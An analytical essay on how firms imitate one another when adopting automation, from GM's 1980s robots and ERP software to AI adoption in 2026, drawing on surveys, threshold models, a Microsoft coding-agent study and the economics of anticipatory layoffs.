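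A boom in which one buyer accounts for 40% of sales is weak evidence of herding among users. Ford and Chrysler automated more cautiously because both were close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s, according to the University of Texas's *Ford's Approach*. The sellers look more like a herd. *Industrial Robots*, an early 1980s magazine article, describes IBM, General Electric, Westinghouse and others rushing into robot making within two years, and quotes an analyst who compared their arrival to a seal of approval. The number of American producers fell from 75 in 1984 to 60 in 1986. GM was both a buyer and a seller, since it owned half of GMF Robotics, its main supplier and by 1984 the country's largest robot seller.

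Demand for robots recovered. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) reported that GMF, by then called GMFanuc, had lost $90 million in orders from carmakers and that its sales bottomed out at $103 million in 1987. Sales reached $223 million in 1990, when U.S. robot orders set a record and 40% of the company's business came from outside the car industry. American robot makers did worse than their customers. A 1991 *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* found that shipments of American-made robots fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, while imports doubled.

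#### What automation did in car plants

The best evidence on whether robots paid off comes from a survey of 62 car assembly plants around the world, not only GM's. In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) distinguished mass production, with large stocks of parts and narrow jobs, from lean production, in which plants hold few spare parts and train workers to find and fix problems. They then split the plants again by the share of production steps that machines performed.

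| Type of plant | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours, 73 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded that a plant needs a lean system to use high levels of automation effectively. The averages support a milder claim. Automated plants needed 13 fewer hours per car than less automated ones under lean production and 11 fewer under mass production, so automation was associated with large labor savings under both systems. The 13-hour figure is uncertain because only a few plants were lean and lightly automated. The best evidence for the stronger claim is that the six plants with the highest quality and productivity had only slightly more automation than the next best groups, but a much leaner organization.

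Hours per car also leave out the cost of the machines. Suppose a mass production plant builds 200,000 cars a year, pays $30 an hour for labor and saves 11 hours on each car by spending $300 million on automation. It saves $66 million a year, and at a 10% discount rate it recovers its investment in the seventh year. If breakdowns wipe out the first year's savings, as they might have at a plant like Hamtramck, it does not break even until the ninth. By then the plant may have changed models and need new equipment.

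### Reengineering and enterprise software

In the 1990s, companies tried to automate office work by redesigning it around computers. Bain & Company's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* quotes the consultants Michael Hammer and James Champy, who defined business process reengineering as the "fundamental rethinking and radical redesign" of how work flows through a company. An insurer might replace five departments, each handling part of a claim, with one employee and a database. Bain claimed to have seen companies halve the cost of a process.

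Promoters of reengineering, like those of the management fashions Abrahamson described, offered the solution before identifying a problem. A University of Birmingham review quotes Hammer's 1990 advice that executives look for problems the company "doesn't even know that it has". A company that follows this advice has no earlier measure of the problem, so it is hard to tell afterward whether the project worked.

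Reports of failure spread almost as widely as the method. *Business Process Re‐engineering*, a 1994 article, put the failure rate above 50%, and the Birmingham review mentions reported rates as high as 70%. Little evidence supports these figures. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, the researcher Mark Hughes examined the five best-known published sources for the 70% figure in 2011, including one by Hammer and Champy, and found no valid and reliable evidence in any of them. Chamberlin (2008), a doctoral thesis, also questions the figure because few people understood what reengineering meant. A survey of such people cannot establish how many reengineering projects there were, let alone how many failed.

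A failure rate also depends on how ambitious the targets are. If a company sets out to halve the cost of handling claims and cuts it by 20%, the project has missed its target but may still have been a good investment. Advocates of reengineering promised dramatic gains, so it was bound to have many failures of this kind.

#### What the software did

Researchers know more about enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which many companies installed in the same years. It keeps a company's orders, stock, accounts and personnel records in one system, so a salesperson's order can update the production plan and the invoice without a clerk retyping it. ERP spread quickly, and by 2002 more than three quarters of the global Fortune 1000 had installed the version made by the German company SAP. Companies could have bought it at the same time without copying one another, because many had to replace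 old programs that might misread dates after 1999.

According to Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, a typical installation of this software cost about $15 million, took 21 months and began to bring benefits after 31 months. About 60% of the cost, or $9 million, went on setting up and adapting the software, usually with help from outside consultants. The consultants were therefore paid whether or not the system ever saved money. The study covered about 350 companies that bought SAP's software between 1986 and 1998. These companies performed better than others on many financial measures, although their performance dipped shortly after installation, and investors valued them more highly.

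*Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2006) tested whether companies bought software because they were already successful and had more money to spend. It used a software vendor's sales records for 623 large companies, which gave separate dates for buying a system and starting to use it. The buyers' sales per employee were no higher than usual when they signed the contract, but about 7% higher once the system was running, so earlier success does not seem to explain the purchases.

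This test is less decisive than it sounds, because the estimate for the time of purchase has a 95% interval from about −8% to +10%, which includes the 7%. The contrast is clearer for sales per dollar of assets, which were about 5% higher at purchase and 17% higher in use. Profitability did not improve. When the researchers accounted for capital as well as labor, ERP had no measurable effect on output, so part of the rise in sales per employee may have come only from companies using more equipment and fewer people.

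Some companies also gained far more than others. When Aral and colleagues added supply chain software to the analysis, the productivity gain from ERP vanished, and the companies using supply chain software were much more productive than the rest. They think companies that succeeded with ERP went on to buy more software, while those that struggled did not. An average company would therefore have gained little from copying the ERP purchase.

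### When copying helped and when it wasted money

GM went wrong by copying the part of Toyota's system that a visitor could see. Helper and Henderson quote a consultant's account of a GM manager whose superior ordered him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew he could not photograph the workers' motivation or their relations with management. Firms imitating AT&T's independent rivals or the buyers of enterprise software faced a similar problem, since they could see the purchase but not the changes to billing, training and job design.

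Copying worked better for firms that could study the whole system up close. MacDuffie and Krafcik found that managers and union officials learned lean production best through a joint venture with a lean plant or by having one nearby. American companies had Japanese-owned plants nearby, which most European companies lacked. Six American-owned plants in the survey were better than average on both quality and productivity, compared with only one European plant, even though the sample included more European plants. Competition may explain some of the difference, because a carmaker near a Japanese factory was probably also losing customers to it.

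Numerical control and robots were both sound technologies that some firms bought too early. Their losses helped others, because makers improved the machines and later customers could see what had gone wrong. But GM's cancellations hurt other firms for a time. Jeff Burnstein, who joined the robot makers' trade association in 1983, told IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* (2017) that the cancellations led to a wave of stories about failure. A smaller manufacturer reading those stories in 1987 might have concluded that robots did not work, when the better conclusion was that GM had installed too many untested ones at once.

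Firms differed greatly in what they could have known at the time. A defense contractor in the 1950s knew that the government was paying. AT&T had its own tests. When Smith announced the Saginaw factory in 1982, GM had little experience of Toyota's methods. The following year, the economists Hunt and Hunt published a study warning that press coverage of robots was exaggerated and that change would be gradual. By 1985 GM had far less excuse because NUMMI was running, yet the company was revising upward its plan for 20,000 robots by 1990.

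Buyers of enterprise software had the least evidence to judge by. A company that saw a competitor start an installation in January 1996 would have had to wait until about August 1998 to see the first benefits, and the largest statistical study of SAP's customers came out in 2002. The company could still have installed the software in one division first and compared that division with the others.

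### Why famous failures mislead

Anyone who knows automation through its famous cases will think it usually fails, whereas success stories make it seem more reliable than it is. If 80 of 100 projects succeed, but authors write about half of the failures and only one in 20 successes, 71% of the projects readers learn about will be failures. The two biases need not cancel out, since a manager may read mostly one kind of story.

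Hamtramck is memorable because a robot smashing windshields makes a better story than thousands of welding robots that did their job in the same years. Business schools also choose cases like it for teaching. Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, for example, belongs to a collection on why smart executives fail.

There are even fewer stories about companies that automate too little. Adler (1991), in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, argued that many American industries had been slow to use new machinery, and noted that the United States had only a third as many robots as Japan. American steelmakers had also been much slower than their foreign competitors to adopt more efficient furnaces and casting methods. A steel company that loses its customers over twenty years because it kept its old furnaces fails less dramatically than GM did, but it may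 lose more.

The survey of car plants and the vendor's sales records are better guides because the researchers did not choose companies based on their results. The sales records include companies that bought the software and never used it. But only 70 of the 90 car plants the researchers visited returned the survey, and the software study left out private companies, whose accounts are not public.

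## How imitation affects the speed of AI diffusion

The share of American firms that use AI has risen since the turn of 2026, when it was about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census Bureau's survey, reports that 17.3% of all U.S. businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six latest rounds and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

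European figures look much higher. In the survey that included the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, only 30% of firms reported no use of AI at the end of 2025, while 32% reported very infrequent use, 29% moderate use and 9% significant use. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks, so a firm that tries a chatbot every few months would answer no, but the European survey would record it as an infrequent user. Counting only moderate and significant use lowers the European figure from 70% to 38%. Nonresponse may explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers excluded about 1,750 of the 5,067 firms in that round because those firms skipped at least one of the main AI questions, and firms with little interest in AI were probably more likely to skip.

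Reported AI adoption is highest in surveys of managers at large companies. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organization used AI regularly, but more than a third of the respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Imitation could therefore affect both how fast new firms start using AI and how fast existing users extend it to other functions.

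### What the feedback formula gives

Cullen and colleagues estimated a reaction slope (β) of 0.704 for Italian firms' robot plans. The feedback formula, 1/(1 − β), then gives a factor of about 3.4, so a subsidy that directly raised robot adoption by 5 percentage points would eventually raise it by about 17 points in total.

A steeper slope makes the total rise larger but slower. With a slope of 0.704, the first two rounds of responses bring only half of the 17 points, and reaching 90% takes seven rounds. With a slope of 0.5, the total is 10 points, but 90% of it arrives within four rounds. If firms need a year to notice what competitors have done and act on it, the Italian slope implies a rise that lasts most of a decade.

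The factor of 3.4 is not a forecast, because the slope is based on firms' plans. If firms carried out only half of the extra plans, the slope would be about 0.35 and the factor about 1.5. The slope also relates a firm's robot adoption to the share of its competitors that use robots or AI, so a competitor that already uses AI does not raise that share by buying a robot. About half of the uninformed firms planned to use generative AI by 2027. If the same is true of new robot buyers, each extra percentage point of robot adoption raises the share by only half a point, which on its own would also lower the factor to about 1.5. Both corrections together lower it to 1.2.

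The Italian slopes for AI imply almost no amplification, though a slope of 0.5, which would double any push, remains possible.

The European slope measures the share of its investment a firm gives to AI, not whether the firm invests in AI at all, so the formula does not apply to it. If a firm raises AI from 8% to 10% of its investment, the number of firms investing in AI stays the same, and its peers have nothing new to respond to. This kind of imitation can increase firms' use of AI once, but it does not prompt further imitation.

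### When firms think their peers are behind

The formula also assumes that firms know how many others have adopted. In the European data, the share of firms that had invested in AI ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria. Firms' average guesses for their own country ranged only from 12% to 22% and were almost unrelated to the actual share. If guesses hardly follow adoption, one firm's adoption does little to influence whether others adopt.

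Suppose that 20% of the firms in an industry would adopt if they expected no competitor to do so, and that each percentage point of adoption they expect raises the actual share by half a point. If everyone knew the true share, adoption would settle at 40%. If firms believed the share was half its true size, adoption would settle at about 27%. Imitation would still add 7 points to the 20%, but the mistaken belief would keep adoption a third below the 40% it would otherwise reach.

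Publishing the true figure would help less than this gap suggests. Firms in the European experiment gave the new figure about a third of the weight and their own guess two thirds. In the example, one announcement would raise adoption from 27% to about 30%. It would have no effect if firms had already guessed correctly, and the guesses in the experiment were in fact close to the official EU count of firms that use AI.

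Imitation can also widen the gap in adoption between countries. Almost half of Italian firms reported no use of AI, compared with 17% of Dutch firms. In a simple example, 10% of firms in one country and 20% in another would adopt regardless of what others do, and both countries have a slope of 0.5. If firms respond only to others at home, adoption settles at 20% and 40%, so imitation doubles the gap. If they respond equally to firms in both countries, adoption settles at 25% and 35%, so the gap stays at 10 points, though average adoption is still 30%.

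Baumann and colleagues found that firms responded to domestic peers but not to foreign ones, and they expect adoption gaps between countries to reinforce themselves. However, the only foreign firms they asked about were German, French and Italian. They chose these countries because they thought the largest economies would have the most influence, but a Portuguese firm may pay more attention to Spanish firms. Vendors also sell the same AI models in every country, which should narrow the gaps whether or not firms respond to foreign peers.

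### Three cautious insurers

So far each extra adopter has had the same effect on the others. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, what can happen when people differ in how many others must act before they join in. His example was a riot, but the reasoning also applies to a hundred insurers that are considering an AI claims system:

| Number of insurers | Adopt once this many others have | Total adopters afterward |
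|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 30 | 70 | 100 |

Each group's adoption is just enough to persuade the next, so all hundred insurers adopt. If three insurers in the second group wait for 20 adopters instead of 10, only seven follow the first ten. Adoption then stops at 17, because everyone else is waiting for at least 20.

The average threshold has risen only from 38 to 38.3, so a survey of the industry's attitude to AI would find almost no change. But someone comparing the two outcomes would probably conclude that the insurers in one industry believed in AI and those in the other did not.

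A small push can restart adoption. If a vendor persuades the three cautious insurers to adopt when the total is 17, the total reaches 20 and the remaining 80 follow. Improving the technology enough to lower every threshold by three has the same result. If insurers act on the belief that only half as many have adopted as really have, adoption stalls at ten. In this model, imitation can stall adoption for a long time and then complete it quickly.

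The experiments don't show whether real firms' thresholds have gaps like this. Each firm saw figures for only one moment, so the experiments estimate an average response, not how many competitors each firm is waiting for. A researcher could ask firms what share of their competitors would have to adopt AI before they started using it, and look for levels at which few firms would join.

### Reversals

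A cascade of adoptions can also collapse, because it is based on very little evidence. AI should be easier to abandon than earlier machines. A firm cannot recover the cost of installing a robot, but it can cancel a software subscription at the end of the month. Being able to cancel also makes a trial cheap, so firms may start and stop using AI faster than they did with robots.

The clearest reversals so far have been of job cuts, which a firm can undo while keeping the technology. Klarna, for example, began recruiting service staff again but kept its chatbot.

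Survey data can wrongly suggest that AI adoption is falling. Willison recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo Global Management published in September 2025, in which AI use at large American companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. The Census Bureau introduced a broader question that November, and the share was about 30% in February 2026 and 41% in October. The new question explains much of the increase from 12% to 30%, but not the rise after February.

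Use of one product can also fall without any loss of confidence in AI. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose access to Anthropic's Claude Code within about a month and should move to a similar tool from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Anyone tracking only Claude Code use at Microsoft would have seen it fall sharply.

### What the adoption curve shows so far

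The shape of the adoption curve may help to show why firms adopt. Young (2009) argues that adopting after contact with users, after enough others have adopted, or after seeing good results each leaves a "footprint" on the curve, and illustrates the approach with the spread of hybrid corn.

Adoption by contact is the easiest to test. In the epidemic equation, the growth in adoption divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share of firms that have adopted, equals λ, the speed at which word spreads. This ratio should stay constant, or fall if some firms are more receptive than others, because the receptive ones adopt first. It can rise when firms wait for enough adopters or for good results, because many of them may then become ready at about the same time, as the insurers did.

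The Census figures allow a rough version of this test. AI use rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 19.8% in the two weeks to May 3, 2026, and then to 24.6% by early October. The second rise was nearly twice as large as the first but took 22 weeks instead of 24. The epidemic equation fits both periods only if λ rises from about 0.36 a year in the first to 0.66 in the second, so contact alone does not explain the curve.

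This is weak evidence of imitation, though. AI models became better and much cheaper during 2026, and a price cut can speed up adoption even if firms ignore each other. A small error could also explain the acceleration, which would vanish if the May figure were one point too low.

Researchers cannot yet use Young's rule that adoption by contact never accelerates past 50%, because at the recent pace American firms as a whole would not reach 50% until about mid-2028. The largest firms should reach it sooner, so researchers could try the test on them first. But the comparable data end in October 2026. On October 19, following an executive order, the Census Bureau began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term replaces artificial intelligence, and some respondents may answer the new question differently.

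### Trying and staying at Microsoft

National surveys cannot show whether a firm that copies its peers goes on to use AI seriously, but a study of individual engineers comes closer. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used Microsoft's records to follow tens of thousands of engineers from January to April 2026. To study who adopts, they looked at Copilot CLI, an agent that programmers direct by typing commands and that can write and edit code largely on its own. They recorded when each engineer first tried it, and counted those who used it on at least five of the first 14 days as staying.

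Engineers were much more likely to try the agent if their colleagues already used it. The link was strongest for "skip-level peers", the people who report to the same manager's manager. When more than a quarter of these peers had used the agent in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had, and the odds of continuing to use it after trying it were 66% higher. When an engineer's direct manager used the agent, the odds of trying it were 82% higher and the odds of continuing were 22% higher.

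Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 2% of engineers with no colleagues using the agent try it in a given week, and 40% of those stay, then out of 1,000 such engineers, 20 try it and 8 stay. With the higher odds of trying and staying, 61 try it and about 32 stay. The number who try it and give up rises from 12 to 29, but the number of regular users quadruples. If colleagues' use causes these differences, copying deepens use, though it affects first trials more.

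Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not establish that imitation affects how fast AI tools spread. They compared engineers in the same division and week, but similar people cluster together, and a team may adopt a tool because it suits the team's work. An engineer's odds of trying the agent were 54% higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues whose code they reviewed used it. The link with use in the wider department, under the same skip-level manager, was stronger, even though engineers see less of that department's work. This adds to the doubt, because a department shares senior managers, training sessions and products, any of which could have led its engineers to adopt together.

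LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks, who distinguishes between engineers who adopt the agents because their colleagues' enthusiasm makes it safe to learn and engineers who adopt them for fear of looking foolish. She says the adoption figures look the same in the short term. Daniel Russo, a software engineering professor, told LeadDev that people try the tools for social reasons, but whether they keep using them depends on fit.

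Other results from the study support Russo. Engineers who had often used an older version of Copilot inside their code editor had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new agent, but were 12 to 15% less likely to stay with it. They already had a tool that worked. The engineers who wrote the most code before the rollout were the most likely to stay.

Regular use seems to matter for output. Engineers who adopted either of Microsoft's two command-line agents early completed about 24% more code changes than a statistical model predicted they would have without it, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. Engineers completed 15% more changes in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without it, and 50% more when they used it on at least five days. Some of this difference may reflect easier work in the weeks of heavy use. The number of changes also doesn't measure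 their value, and the researchers work for a company that sells these tools.

Unlike firms, engineers can try the agent in an afternoon at their employer's expense. But if firms behave similarly, counts of adopters will overstate how much imitation has contributed to the work AI does.

### Organizational limits and capable agents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people, organizations and institutions can change. Better models can appear every few months, but companies still have to turn them into products and reorganize work around them. Factories gained little from electricity at first, because they put electric motors in buildings designed for steam power. The large gains came decades later, after factories had changed their layouts and reorganized the work.

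Firms' own explanations fit this view. In the European survey, the two most common barriers among firms with little or no use of AI were seeing no use for it and lacking the skills. A competitor's example can suggest how a firm might use AI, but the firm still needs the skills to do so.

Others expect more capable agents to avoid most of these delays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an agent that works like a newly hired remote employee would be far easier for a company to use than a chatbot. It would use the company's existing software and take instructions as a person does. Adoption could then jump because the company would not have to redesign its work first.

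The disagreement is over whether agents can do the work that surrounds a task. At AT&T, an agent that could both connect calls and write the operators' billing tickets would have needed no new billing system. If the agent had handled the calls but made occasional billing errors, AT&T would have had to decide who would find them.

Evidence from programming partly supports both sides. Microsoft's engineers fitted agents into their existing work within weeks, and their output rose. But the researcher Michaela Greiler warns in the LeadDev article of "code review surrender", in which engineers approve AI-written code after a quick check because there is too much of it to review properly. Agents had shifted the limit on output from writing code to reviewing it. Programming is also unusually well suited to agents, since the work is already digital and programmers can test much of it automatically.

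The evidence to late 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor better for most of the economy. About a quarter of American firms use AI, and most of them use it in a few functions. However, most of these data describe firms' use of earlier models. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than tenfold in about a year, and companies have had only weeks to respond to the latest result. If agents do remove the organizational limits, the 57% of adopters that use AI in three or fewer functions should shrink quickly as a share, including among firms that have just started.

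The effect of imitation on AI diffusion depends on how much firms must reorganize to use AI well. General Motors copied Toyota's visible machines but missed the management that made Toyota's plants work. If organizational change is the main limit, firms that copy a competitor's AI purchase will make the same mistake, and the gap between how many firms adopt AI and how deeply they use it will widen. If an agent can do the job without that change, the purchase is most of what a firm needs to copy, and imitation could spread effective use quickly.

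### If job cuts spread faster than working systems

Imitation can spread job cuts faster than the technology that is supposed to justify them, because a company can announce a layoff within weeks of a competitor's, while a system that can do the laid-off workers' jobs may take years to build. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey of executives, large cuts in anticipation of AI were about ten times as common as large cuts because of AI already in use.

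Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 claims handlers who cost $80,000 a year each, and hires 100 contractors at $120,000 a year each until its AI system works. Dismissing the handlers early costs it an extra $4 million a year. If agents are as capable as Aschenbrenner expected and the system is ready in six months, the insurer loses $2 million and recovers it within three months from the $8 million a year it then saves on wages. If the insurer has to reorganize its work first and needs three years, it loses $12 million and takes another year and a half to recover it. These figures exclude severance, the price of the system and any customers who leave because of slow claims.

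The workers' prospects also depend on how soon the systems arrive. Suppose 20 insurers copy the cut in the same quarter, so that 2,000 claims handlers look for work while none of their usual employers is hiring. If the systems are years away, insurers will soon need many of these people again, though perhaps as contractors or at lower pay, but if the systems arrive within months, the jobs will not come back. The insurers would then have been right about the technology, but because they imitated each other, the handlers would have had much less time to find other work than AT&T's operators, whose exchanges converted city by city over decades.

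So far, few firms report that AI has changed their total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau question about AI's effect on total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of respondents said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used AI.

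Effects on jobs may depend more on how deeply firms use AI than on whether they adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that employment fell more often where firms had built AI into their business functions and invested in it, but not where workers only used it for individual tasks. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a shrinking firm may turn to AI to cope with fewer people. The finding still suggests a way to recognize job cuts made in imitation of other firms. They should also appear at firms that hardly use AI, while cuts that AI made possible should be concentrated at firms that use it in many functions.
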